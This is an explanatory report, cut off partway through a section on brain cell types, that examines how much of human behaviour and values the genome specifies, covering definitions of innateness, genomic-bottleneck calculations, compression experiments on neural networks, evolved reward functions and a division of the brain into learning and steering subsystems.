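# How much of human behaviour and values the genome specifies, and how much is learned

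## What it would mean for genes to specify a behaviour or a value

Psychology, genetics, neuroscience and philosophy all ask how much of human behaviour and values comes from the genome and how much each person learns, a question popularly known as nature versus nurture. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) explains that every trait needs both genes and an environment to develop, so the answer cannot be one or the other. Researchers still dispute what the genes contribute. A newborn's brain might come with ready-made responses to the important situations of life, or with little more than a capacity to learn and a few things that feel good or bad.

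The question is harder for values than for sneezing. Suppose someone cares about her children, fairness and a football club. She did not inherit her attachment to the club, but it is much less clear whether she inherited anything that could properly be called caring about fairness. The answer depends partly on what it would mean to inherit such a concern.

### How genes act on a brain

Most genes are stretches of DNA that cells use as patterns for building proteins. Some of these proteins determine what type of cell a young neuron becomes. Others sit on cell surfaces and steer growing nerve fibres towards one target and away from another, or form the receptors through which one neuron affects the next. Other stretches of DNA control which cells make which protein, and when. None of this contains a description of a behaviour. An older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry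 quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that if genes code for anything, they code for the order of amino acids in a protein. On this view, genes affect what happens further downstream but do not encode it. The entry compares this to Watergate, where President Nixon ordered the cover-up that led to his downfall, but did not order the downfall itself.

Genes can still specify a behaviour in a looser but useful sense, if development under the species' normal conditions reliably builds circuitry that produces the behaviour without the animal having to learn it.

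### Four things genes might specify

That sense covers four rather different inheritances.

- A behaviour program is neural circuitry, built without relevant learning, that produces a particular action in a particular situation.
- A reward function is the rule by which the brain scores what is happening as good or bad for the purpose of learning. The score is the reward, and it can be negative.
- An innate detector is a simple circuit, also built without relevant learning, that responds to a crude cue such as a face-like pattern. Some authors call it a classifier.
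- Learning machinery is the equipment that does the learning: the architecture (what connects to what), the learning rules (how experience changes the connections) and the learning rates (how quickly).

Reward is easy to confuse with learned predictions of reward. When a child bites into a ripe strawberry, the sweetness produces reward. After she has eaten a few, the sight of one excites her before she tastes it. That excitement reflects a learned value estimate, the brain's prediction of how much reward a situation or action leads to. On this view, genes supply the rule that assigns reward to sweetness, while experience supplies the estimate for strawberries. The estimate rises when the reward is better than predicted and falls after several sour strawberries.

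An adult who hears a baby cry might pick it up and rock it. Any of the first three inheritances could produce this behaviour, and they would usually look the same. The adult's behaviour would differ between them when rocking stops working, say because the baby has an earache.

If the adult has a behaviour program for rocking, the cry sets off the action much as a touch on the palm sets off a newborn's grasp. Someone who had never held a baby would rock it competently at the first attempt. An earache that rocking couldn't soothe would make little difference, because the program responds to the cry whether or not rocking works. The adult might learn to override the urge to rock, but it should return with each new cry.

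If the genome instead specified a reward function, the adult would inherit only the tendency to find crying unpleasant and quiet a relief, and would have to learn that rocking brings quiet, by trial or by watching other people. First-time parents should therefore be clumsy at it. When the baby has an earache and rocking stops working, the learned value estimate for rocking should fall, and the adult should try feeding, a walk or a doctor. Earplugs end the noise as well as comforting does, so if the reward function depended only on the noise, many parents should use them. If few do, either the inherited reward function depends on more than the noise, or the parents have learned to care about the baby for other reasons.

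An innate detector recognises a baby's cry by some crude feature of the sound, such as its pitch and the way it rises and falls. The cry therefore keeps seizing the adult's attention however many remedies have failed, and a cat outside the window at night may seize it too. The detector can be used to predict what will rouse the adult, but not what the adult will do next. To affect behaviour, it has to feed into something else: a behaviour program, a reward function, or a system that directs attention and so determines what the adult learns about. The learning machinery affects how many times rocking has to fail before the adult gives up on it.

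Older theories of instinct did not separate these. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular emotion about them, and to act on them in a particular way, or at least have the impulse to. This definition combines a detector, something close to a reward function and a behaviour program. The concept was so broad that some writers at the time counted two human instincts and others as many as 110, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. William James thought that most instincts exist to start a habit and then fade. If he was right, we can't tell what adults inherited by watching them do things they have practised. For example, a parent could have inherited a program for rocking a baby that mattered only on the first night, and learned everything after that.

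### Two meanings of "values"

In this report, as in ordinary speech, a person's values are what she cares about and acts for, from foods to moral principles. In theories of learning, "value" usually means predicted reward, which is the learned value estimate. The two can differ. For example, a smoker's brain may predict a lot of reward from a cigarette while the smoker cares far more about quitting.

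Even the ordinary meaning of "value" is unclear. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes on the neuroscience of motivation, has complained more than once that proponents of shard theory, an account on which human values grow out of simple inherited reward circuitry, write "values" where he would write "desires". He illustrates this with a list of things he likes: a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani, and thousands more. Nobody supposes that each item has its own gene. Genes that affect taste presumably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty to his liking for the river, though a first kiss on its bank would also have made him like the river more.

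Whether "values are learned" is a bold claim therefore depends on what counts as a value. If values are particular likings, the claim is close to a truism. It is bolder if they include things like minding that other people suffer or wanting their respect, because people could conceivably inherit those fairly directly. Byrnes also objects to shard theorists' description of the inherited reward circuitry as "crude". He thinks it is intricate, though far less so than the sum of what an adult wants.

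### The trouble with "innate"

The obvious word for whatever people do not learn is "innate", but it has caused disputes, the best known of which is about the pecking of chicks. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist, founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, with Niko Tinbergen around the time of the Second World War. The early ethologists called a behaviour innate if it had a constant form, was typical of the species, developed in animals raised alone, and appeared complete without practice. Their favourite test was the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher might raise a songbird out of hearing of its own kind and then observe what it sings. Lorenz also held that experience does not make instinctive behaviour more flexible. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, this view contradicted nearly everything that earlier writers had assumed about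 instinct.

A chick pecks within hours of hatching, without teaching or practice, and Lorenz took this as a clear case of innate behaviour. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman disagreed in a 1953 critique. He drew on the work of the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had used warm Vaseline to make eggshells translucent so that he could watch the embryos. Kuo saw that the embryo's neck is bent over its chest, so its heartbeat moves its head up and down. Later the embryo nods by itself, and its bill begins to open and close with the nod. Lehrman thought that pecking develops from these movements, and that scientists who call it innate stop investigating before they have explained how it develops.

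Kuo's observations do not show quite that much. He saw nodding come before pecking, but that does not establish that a chick must have nodded to be able to peck. Even if nodding is necessary, a heartbeat carries no information about grain. Lehrman made a more durable point about method, which was that rearing an animal without some experience shows only that this experience was unnecessary and leaves open whether others were needed. By 1963 Tinbergen had accepted the point and thought the label "innate" did more harm than good in research.

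Lorenz answered in 1965 by applying the word "innate" to information rather than to behaviours. People grow calluses where their hands rub against tools, so the position of the callus reflects what happened to the hand. Ostriches hatch with calluses already in the places where their legs will press on the ground, and that fit must have come from natural selection acting on their ancestors. His behavioural example was the male stickleback, which he said attacks objects that are red underneath, as rival males are, even if it has never met a rival. *Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) reports that later researchers failed to replicate this finding. The distinction between the two sources of information does not depend on that example, but it is hard to apply to intermediate cases. Mallard ducklings recognise the call of adult mallards better if they have heard their own calls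 inside the egg, and those calls differ from the adult one in many ways. Hearing their own calls does not teach the ducklings the adult call, but it does more than keep them alive and growing.

Mameli and Bateson examined 26 proposed definitions of "innate" and found problems with all of them. "Present at birth" includes what a fetus learns in the womb and excludes sexual behaviour. "Genetically determined" applies to no trait, and "genetically influenced" applies to every trait. "Typical of the species" includes the belief that water is a liquid, which children learn by encountering water. Defining innate traits as Darwinian adaptations also fails. Selection may well have favoured the genes that lead ospreys to snatch fish from the surface of the water, yet each young osprey needs long practice to do it. Mameli and Bateson judged eight of the definitions scientifically useful, but these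 eight classify some cases differently. They classify cases under four of the eight as follows.

| Trait | Selection on genetic variation produced it | Typical of the species | An evolved mechanism protects it once developed | Not due to evolved plasticity or to evolutionarily abnormal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming in rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smiling in infants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
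| Fish-catching in ospreys | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reproductive behaviour of queen bees | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Belief that water is a liquid | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder | No | No | No | Yes |

Showing that a trait is an adaptation does not show that it is hard to change or that it develops without learning. Mameli and Bateson allow that these properties may tend to occur together in some domains, perhaps in insect behaviour, even if they do not in human thought. When they wrote, nobody had counted how often the properties occur together. Until somebody does, Mameli and Bateson would prefer scientists to say which property they mean.

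Others think it is too early to give up. *Conceived This Way* (2018) defends the distinction between innate and acquired by measuring how much different factors in development contribute to a trait. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends the simplest definition, that a trait is innate if it is not learned. An old objection is that if a pill could give someone a command of Latin, their Latin would be unlearned but surely not innate. Ritchie replies that the definition is meant only to separate what people learn from the equipment they learn it with, and no theory of that equipment includes pills. Mameli and Bateson had objected that scientists do not agree on what learning is. For Ritchie's purpose, scientists need only agree on some things that all learning requires, such as input caused by the environment. They can then agree that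 a process without such input is not learning, whichever theory they hold.

From here on, this report uses a version of Ritchie's definition as its working definition. A circuit is innate if it develops without relevant learning, meaning learning from experience of the things it responds to or acts on. A face detector in an infant who has never seen a face is innate, even if the eye needed other stimulation to grow properly. Pecking is also innate, whether or not the heartbeat contributes to its development, because the chick had met no food. The mallard's response to the adult call remains a borderline case, which seems right. The definition is deliberately narrow, so an innate behaviour may first appear at puberty, and experience may reshape it afterwards.

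### What everyone has, and what makes people differ

Under any definition of "inborn", people can still confuse inborn traits with heritable ones. A trait's heritability is the share of the differences between people in that trait that is associated with genetic differences between them. Genes are indispensable for growing two legs, but in a population where the only people without two legs lost one in an accident, genetic differences account for none of the variation in the number of legs, so its heritability is zero. Mameli and Bateson use this example to show that a trait can be clearly inborn and not heritable at all.

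A learned preference can also be heritable. If genes affect how rewarding people find sweetness, a taste for baklava might be quite heritable, even though people acquire it only by eating baklava. A study of why people differ can therefore show that genes influence a value without showing whether they act through a behaviour program, a reward function, a detector or the speed of learning. It can also miss a genetic influence entirely if the relevant genes are the same in everyone.

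### Evolved modules and universal learning

Two broad camps had formed around these questions before the more recent accounts appeared. According to one view, evolved modularity, the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection for a recurring problem such as choosing a mate, spotting a cheat or recognising kin. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are the best-known advocates of this view in evolutionary psychology. Its standard example is language. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear contains too little evidence to determine the grammar they acquire, so some of that grammar must be innate.

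Ritchie describes how Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues ran a modern test of Chomsky's argument. In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", the word "one" stands for "red ball", which shows that "red ball" forms a unit inside the phrase "this red ball". Only 0.02 per cent of the sentences in which adults used "one" this way when speaking to children revealed that structure. Yet eighteen-month-old infants looked at pictures as though they already understood it. The result favours the idea that children are specialised to learn language, but the infants may have learned from those rare sentences, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the result.

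Modularists accept that people learn. They expect each mechanism to take in its own kind of information, and development to rely on regularities that every child meets, such as gravity and solid objects. They often infer, less convincingly, that because people faced some problem in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, a mechanism for solving it must develop in everyone today. Mameli and Bateson object that selection may not have protected the mechanism's development against changes in upbringing, and that the world children grow up in has changed a great deal since then.

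The universal learning hypothesis, which is more popular among computational neuroscientists, holds that the genome supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that everything else in the mind is learned. The idea goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same structure throughout, which suggests that it applies one general learning method to different inputs. A general learner without a reward function would have no reason to pursue one thing rather than another, so the hypothesis doesn't treat the mind as a blank slate and relies on inherited reward machinery to explain much of what human beings have in common. Its advocates need to explain how so little machinery produces attachments as specific and widespread as love of one's own children.

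Both camps accept that something is innate, because learning requires some inherited capacity to learn. Ritchie, following the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, argues that they disagree about how many of the inherited learning systems serve only one subject and how many serve any subject, with a continuum of positions in between. The disagreement can be narrow, as it is over the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds more strongly to faces than to other images. Some studies found strong responses in nearly the same place when people looked at things they were expert at recognising. Both camps agree that recognising faces takes experience, but one concludes that the patch is specialised for faces, and the other that it serves any category of similar-looking things with which a person has had enough practice.

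## Calculations and simulations of what a genome can encode

DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical letter, so each letter carries at most two bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The number of letters therefore limits how much information a child can inherit through DNA, including any about behaviour. Researchers have compared this limit with the amount of information needed to describe a brain.

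### The capacity calculation

The genome of a small enough animal can hold much more information than is needed to list the connections between its neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 10⁸ letters of DNA, which can hold up to 2 × 10⁸ bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare this with a table showing which neuron connects to which. The table has 302 rows and 302 columns, so it needs about 9 × 10⁴ bits, and a few times more if it also records the strength of each connection. The worm's genome could hold about two thousand copies of the table without connection strengths.

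The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, had already done the sum for people. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Saying where one connection ends means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37, bits. The full list comes to

10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

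The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Even if every letter described the brain, the genome would be about 600,000 times too small to specify all the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues used rounder numbers for the cortex alone, about 10⁹ bits of genome against at least 10¹⁵ bits of connections, and found a similar gap. They and Zador call this gap the genomic bottleneck.

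The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections, and must contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Other rules rely on the surface molecules that steer growing nerve fibres. One set of rules can build the same small module repeatedly across the cortex.

Another of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the game's rules. This rule would produce a very intricate network, but it describes a learning procedure and a standard of success. A genome built on that plan would specify learning machinery and a reward function, and experience would determine most of the wiring. So people on every side of the debate can agree that the genome contains wiring rules.

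Chance also affects the connections that the rules produce. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that the exact connections can't be predicted from the genome alone, because they also depend on the environment and on random variation in development and gene activity. Some of what the genome doesn't specify is therefore neither inherited nor learned.

### Zador's case for inborn behaviour

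Zador thinks the genome encodes most animal behaviour, mainly because animals can do so much so early in life. When he wrote, artificial neural networks, which are simulated units joined by connections of adjustable strength, needed enormous numbers of examples. One system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10⁷ question-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to get as many. Some researchers replied that children learn mainly from unlabelled sights and sounds, which are far more plentiful. Zador answered that many animals have too little time even for that, since colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hunt from the start.

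Zador also argued that natural selection should favour innate ability. Suppose that one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and takes a month to catch up. If their adult abilities are equal, more of the first species will survive the month, and they can breed sooner. Selection favours learning when it leads to better adult performance, as it may in a changeable environment. In his example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where nearby fruit trees are.

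The colt and the spider are good evidence that walking and hunting need little learning. Zador also cites a squirrel that jumps from tree to tree within months of birth, but this is weaker evidence because a squirrel can practise a lot in that time. His "most" may well be right for animals in general, because insects and other short-lived creatures have little time to learn. It is harder to apply to people, whom he calls outliers because they stay immature for so long.

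Zador's mammalian examples are also mixed. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow, which is close to purely inherited behaviour. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, and they form a new one for each new place. They inherit the ability to make maps but learn the layout of each place. Zador thinks face recognition and language work in much the same way. If human values do too, his argument is compatible with people learning nearly all the specific things they care about.

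### A small network that generates a large one

Zador's claim holds only if compact wiring rules can produce particular abilities. A rule that only produces a regular grid, for example, would not enable a spider to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, therefore tested whether a small amount of information could generate a network that performs a task before any training.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network, which represents the brain, had 784 input units for the pixels of an image, 800 units in the middle and ten outputs, one for each digit. It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them connection strengths. The "genome" was a set of much smaller networks. Each unit in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, roughly like the molecular tags on a cell's surface. A small network took the labels of two units and produced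 the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced all the connection strengths.

The researchers then alternated between the two levels:

1. They started the large network with random connections and trained it briefly on 10,000 images.
2. They trained the small networks to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as they could.
3. They rebuilt the large network from the small ones, which lost some detail, and trained it again from there.

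After 500 rounds, they rebuilt the large network once more and tested it on new images without further training. With 1,973 numbers in the small networks, a 322-fold compression, the large network recognised 94 per cent of the digits. Guessing would have given 10 per cent, and full training without compression about 98 per cent. With only 613 numbers, a 1,038-fold compression, it recognised 79 per cent.

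To test whether the small networks had merely learned a useful range of connection strengths, the researchers shuffled the strengths among the connections. Accuracy fell to chance, so the ability depended on which connection had which strength. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than one with the usual random start. An inherited starting state can apparently help an animal learn something without containing any of that knowledge, which is one way genes could supply learning machinery.

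The researchers had hoped that compression would keep only the most generally useful features of the wiring. To test this, they trained the compressed digit network on pictures of clothes. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random connections, so it had inherited little beyond an ability to read digits. The researchers suspected that the digits were too easy to require general knowledge of images.

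Results were better on harder tasks. A nine-layer network for sorting colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, got 76 per cent right before training with its wiring compressed 92-fold, compared with 89 per cent after full training. The compressed wiring also helped a new network learn to read house numbers, depending on which layers the researchers transferred. When they transferred only the first layer, the new network reached 50 per cent accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied the uncompressed layer. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers pick out features that most images share, while late layers distinguish the particular categories.

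The method also worked on tasks in which a network learns from reward. In the video game BeamRider, the compressed network played nearly as well before training as the original did after training, even when compressed about 3,500 times. The network controlling a simulated running cheetah could be compressed much less, and the main results come from one compressed only 4.9 times. Cheetahs that learned from scratch often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the cheetahs with compressed networks did badly at first but adapted faster than the others, which had to unlearn their odd movements. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that a tight bottleneck favours simple solutions that adapt well.

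These experiments show that an ability can survive severe compression, but they don't model how evolution would find the compressed version. In each round, the researchers adjusted the "genome" to match connections that the large network had just learned. Real animals can't write what they have learned into their DNA, and the paper describes this step as biologically unrealistic. The compression is also far short of the several hundred thousand times that the human figures require, though this shortfall matters less than it seems to. According to the paper, the number of tags needed to give each neuron a unique label grows only as the logarithm of the number of neurons, so about 33 would be enough for 10¹⁰ neurons. A genome can therefore produce a brain of almost any size, but it is difficult to make the connections do something complicated and specific.

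Other simulations more closely resemble evolution and real nervous systems. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) summarises 2022 work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. Their networks could perform some basic computations and control movement without learning how. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) addresses a young animal's need to behave sensibly while its brain is still growing. The researchers evolved a compact generator that produces the connection between two neurons from their positions and the animal's age. They used it to steer simulated animals towards a light or along with a moving pattern.

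Generators that Fehrman and colleagues selected for performance at a single age usually failed at other ages. Those selected for performance at just three ages generally worked throughout development, though more reliably for following the pattern than for finding the light. The connections changed a great deal as the animal grew, although the behaviour did not. They specified in advance when and where each neuron appeared, so their generator did only part of what a genome does.

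*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation in which the mapped wiring of a real adult fly's nervous system controlled a simulated body without any training. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. It reached 18 per cent when the researchers rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit. As with the shuffled digits, performance depended on the arrangement. The result doesn't show how much of the wiring genes specify, because an adult fly's wiring may include effects of its experience.

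### Does a small genome mean that people learn most things?

Even if the genome is too small to describe the brain, experience need not supply the rest, because a short set of instructions can produce more detail than it contains. For example, a few lines of computer code can print the first million digits of pi by calculating them, without storing them or getting them from an outside source. In the same way, 1,973 numbers produced a network that could recognise digits it had never been shown.

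However, most million-digit sequences have no short program that prints them. With 10⁹ bits, there are at most 2^(10⁹) possible genomes, so under fixed conditions they can produce at most that many different brains. If a wiring diagram takes 10¹⁵ bits to describe, there are about 2^(10¹⁵) possible diagrams, and genomes can produce only a tiny fraction of them. The diagrams that evolution can produce have a lot of regularity, such as repeated parts or rules that apply to whole classes of cells.

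*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of this regularity. The researchers built networks from a chain of identical modules and gave them memory tasks, such as reporting whether the last few digits of a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones. Remembering more digits took more modules. When the researchers trained the links between modules directly, the number of trained values grew with every added module, and links in different parts of the chain bore almost no resemblance to each other. When a small network generated the links, the number of trained values stayed nearly constant and the links were much the same all along the chain. Both kinds of network solved the tasks. A task that repeats the same step many times suits a small genome very well, but it is not yet known how many of the tasks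 animals face are like that.

The capacity limit also matters much less for small circuits. One per cent of 10⁹ bits would hold the bare connection tables of about a hundred *C. elegans* worms, and the wiring listed in one such table is enough for an animal to find food, lay eggs and back away from a touch on the nose. The calculation therefore leaves room for many inborn circuits in the human brain, provided they are small. Nor does the capacity limit explain why babies are not born knowing English. The text of a good-sized English dictionary would fit into 10⁹ bits, but English is far too recent and too local for natural selection to have encoded it in the genome.

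Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, so a vertebrate can have a much longer genome than ours. He takes this as a hint that the bottleneck may be useful. But the comparison is weak evidence either way, because a longer genome does not always contain more information. The extra DNA may consist largely of repeats.

The genome also doesn't need to encode information that the environment reliably supplies, such as a belief that every child will acquire anyway. Modularists like Tooby and Cosmides expect development to rely on such regularities. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) similarly suggest that genes might specify the ingredients of an adaptive process, which would then produce the result during development.

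This weakens the argument from capacity in both directions. An adult brain can contain far more information than the genome because much of it comes from outside. But this outside information may be nearly the same for everyone, so a value could be universal without being innate. For example, all children depend on other people for years, so they might all come to care what others think of them, even if the genome contained nothing more specific than a liking for food and warmth. We can't determine from the calculation whether this happens.

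### What natural selection would favour encoding

Shuvaev and colleagues add a simple model of survival to their simulation to examine which abilities are worth encoding in the genome, as well as how much it could hold. In the model, an animal that makes a mistake is more likely to die, so within several dozen generations animals born with an ability replace those that have to learn it. On this model, selection should make as much as possible inborn. They concede that it does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

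Hinton and Nowlan had already found a reason for selection to stop sooner. Their simulated organism has 20 possible connections, and it gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One form makes the connection, another leaves it out, and the third, written "?", installs a switch that the organism can set. During its life, the organism tries random settings of its switches and keeps the right combination if it finds it.

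Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and an organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none. Even if an organism had all 20 right, its offspring probably would not, because mating mixes its genes with a partner's different ones. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has about one chance in a thousand of success at each try, so it may well succeed in its lifetime, and it passes on its ten correct genes more often. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Nothing the organism learns enters its genes, but over the generations correct genes replace many of the switches.

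Genes that set switches correctly do not replace all the genes that leave switches to learning. An organism with three switches left to learn needs only about eight tries, so a gene that set one of them correctly would save it very little. Hinton and Nowlan observed that selection for fixing the last few connections was very weak. Evolution can therefore leave something to learning simply because every animal learns it quickly. This reason differs from the one in Zador's example of the fruit trees, because the environment in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never changes.

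A wrong try does no harm in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation but can be fatal in the survival model. Together, the two models suggest that animals should inherit their response to a swooping hawk, which they might get only one chance to learn, but can safely learn which berries are ripe. Neither model is very realistic. Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme, and they accept that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if partial solutions are usually useful by themselves. Evolution could then reach the answer step by step without learning.

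Hinton and Nowlan make an assumption that bears directly on values, which is that the organism can tell when it has found the right combination of switch settings. Otherwise it would keep changing them forever. They say in a footnote that this ability must evolve before learning can help. In this report's terms, an animal that learns by trial and error needs an inherited reward function, however simple.

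Ackley and Littman (1991) let the reward function evolve as well. The genes of their simulated creatures set up an action network, which decides what the creature does, and an evaluation network, which scores how well things are going. During its life, a creature learns by changing its action network to get better scores from the evaluation network it was born with. The genes can therefore specify a behaviour program (the starting state of the action network), a reward function (the evaluation network), or some of each. Selection rather than the researchers shaped the creatures' goals, since a creature that scored starvation highly would learn to starve and leave few descendants. Good scores do not guarantee survival, though, and the population Ackley and Littman describe eventually died out after a period of success.

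Natural selection favours fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, but an animal can't use fitness as its reward function because no sense organ detects it. The review *Learning and evolution* observes that the senses deliver a huge amount of information, which reflects only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Fitness would also come too late to serve as a reward. An animal that got its first reward when it had offspring would have had nothing to guide it in finding food when it was young, and would probably have starved.

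Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. Theories of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, usually take the reward function as given. In their framework, one takes a particular kind of learner and a range of environments that it might be born into. For each candidate reward function, the learner spends its life trying to get reward of that kind, and one then measures the fitness it achieved. The optimal reward function r* is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

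r* = the r that maximises E[fitness of a life spent learning from r],

where E is the average over environments and over the different ways a life in each of them might go.

The learner never receives the fitness score, which is used only to compare reward functions. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner's limitations. An animal with unlimited foresight and perfect knowledge could be rewarded for fitness itself and would work out that it needed to eat. A real animal does better with rewards for things that it can detect at once and that usually lead to fitness, such as sweetness, warmth or company. It may also do better if it enjoys turning over stones before it is old enough to eat what lives under them, because it will know where to find food later.

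Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude that rewards such as food and the reward of doing something for its own sake differ in how directly they contribute to evolutionary success, with no sharp line between them. On this account, there is no reason to expect people to want descendants above everything else, or to find it odd that they enjoy music and gossip. It also implies that an inherited reward can outlast its usefulness. A liking for sweetness helped when ripe fruit was the main sweet food, but it may do harm where sugar is cheap.

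These models give a reason for genes to specify rewards rather than every action. A few rewards can guide an animal through situations that its ancestors never met. The models don't show which rewards humans inherit. In a simulation, the programmer can write a reward for anything the computer can calculate, but a genome has to build each reward out of cells. It is fairly easy to imagine how a genome could do this for sweetness, because the tongue has receptors for it and nerve fibres run from them to the brain. It is harder to imagine for a broken promise, because no receptor detects one.

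## Evidence from brain anatomy and cell types

If genes have to build rewards and reflexes out of cells, some parts of the brain should be full of specific inherited circuitry, and they may look different from the parts that learn. Steven Byrnes thinks they do, and divides the brain into a subsystem where the genome specifies what the circuits do and another where it specifies only how they learn. Recent maps of the brain's cells give this division some support.

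### A subsystem that learns and a subsystem that steers

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) says that part of a brain learns from scratch if its signals are no more useful to the animal than chance until it has learned something. He compares this to memory, since being able to recall things is very useful but a newborn has hardly anything to recall. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch, and he calls them the learning subsystem. The striatum, beneath the cortex, helps to select actions, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps to coordinate movement. He defines the three structures broadly enough to include the hippocampus and the amygdala. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. Byrnes puts the whole subsystem at over 90 per cent.

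The rest is the steering subsystem. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates things like hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, compares the steering subsystem's circuits to the part of a company's tax software that attaches a form to every return from California. That rule doesn't follow from any general principle, so a programmer has to write it in. In the same way, he thinks, the genome has to specify which muscles contract when an animal vomits.

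A brain structure that learns from scratch still inherits its learning machinery. On Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem contains everything else people inherit: the behaviour programs, innate detectors and reward function.

The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem by sending it reward signals, error signals and chemical signals that change how an area learns from moment to moment. Byrnes uses this to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with a broadly similar cortex. In his deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. Signals also go the other way, though how inherited circuits could respond to learned concepts is a separate problem. Adam Marblestone, a researcher sympathetic to the theory, notes in Asterisk that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neurons that release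 dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's main learning centre. If human brains work similarly, different areas learn from different signals, and a single "reward" is a simplification.

Hunger shows how one steering circuit might work. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes more active in response to ghrelin, a hormone released by an empty stomach. Hormones from a full gut and from fat cells make it less active, as Byrnes explains in *Re SMTM*. He thinks that when the body is short of food, the circuit produces the feeling of hunger, makes food more rewarding, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. None of this requires the animal to know what food is or where to find it, which the learning subsystem has to discover.

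The steering subsystem also needs its own sensory input. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that the genome could not have used the visual cortex for this. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent expanding dark shapes. This would explain why mammals process visual input in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Taste and smell also have separate routes to each subsystem.

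Byrnes roughly guesses that describing the inherited reward circuitry in pseudocode, an informal version of computer code, might take thousands of lines, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. In a review of a book about the hypothalamus, he estimates, with low confidence, that this structure alone would take a few thousand lines. Nobody has written the code, so these numbers are only impressions. Even so, a few thousand lines of text would take up well under a thousandth of the genome's capacity and would be enough to describe many quite specific drives.

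### Where the brain has the most kinds of cells

If Byrnes is right, the steering subsystem should need many kinds of specialised parts, while the learning subsystem could repeat a few kinds many times. Neuroscientists can now check this by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells and grouping cells with similar patterns into types. They then use slices of brain tissue to locate each type.

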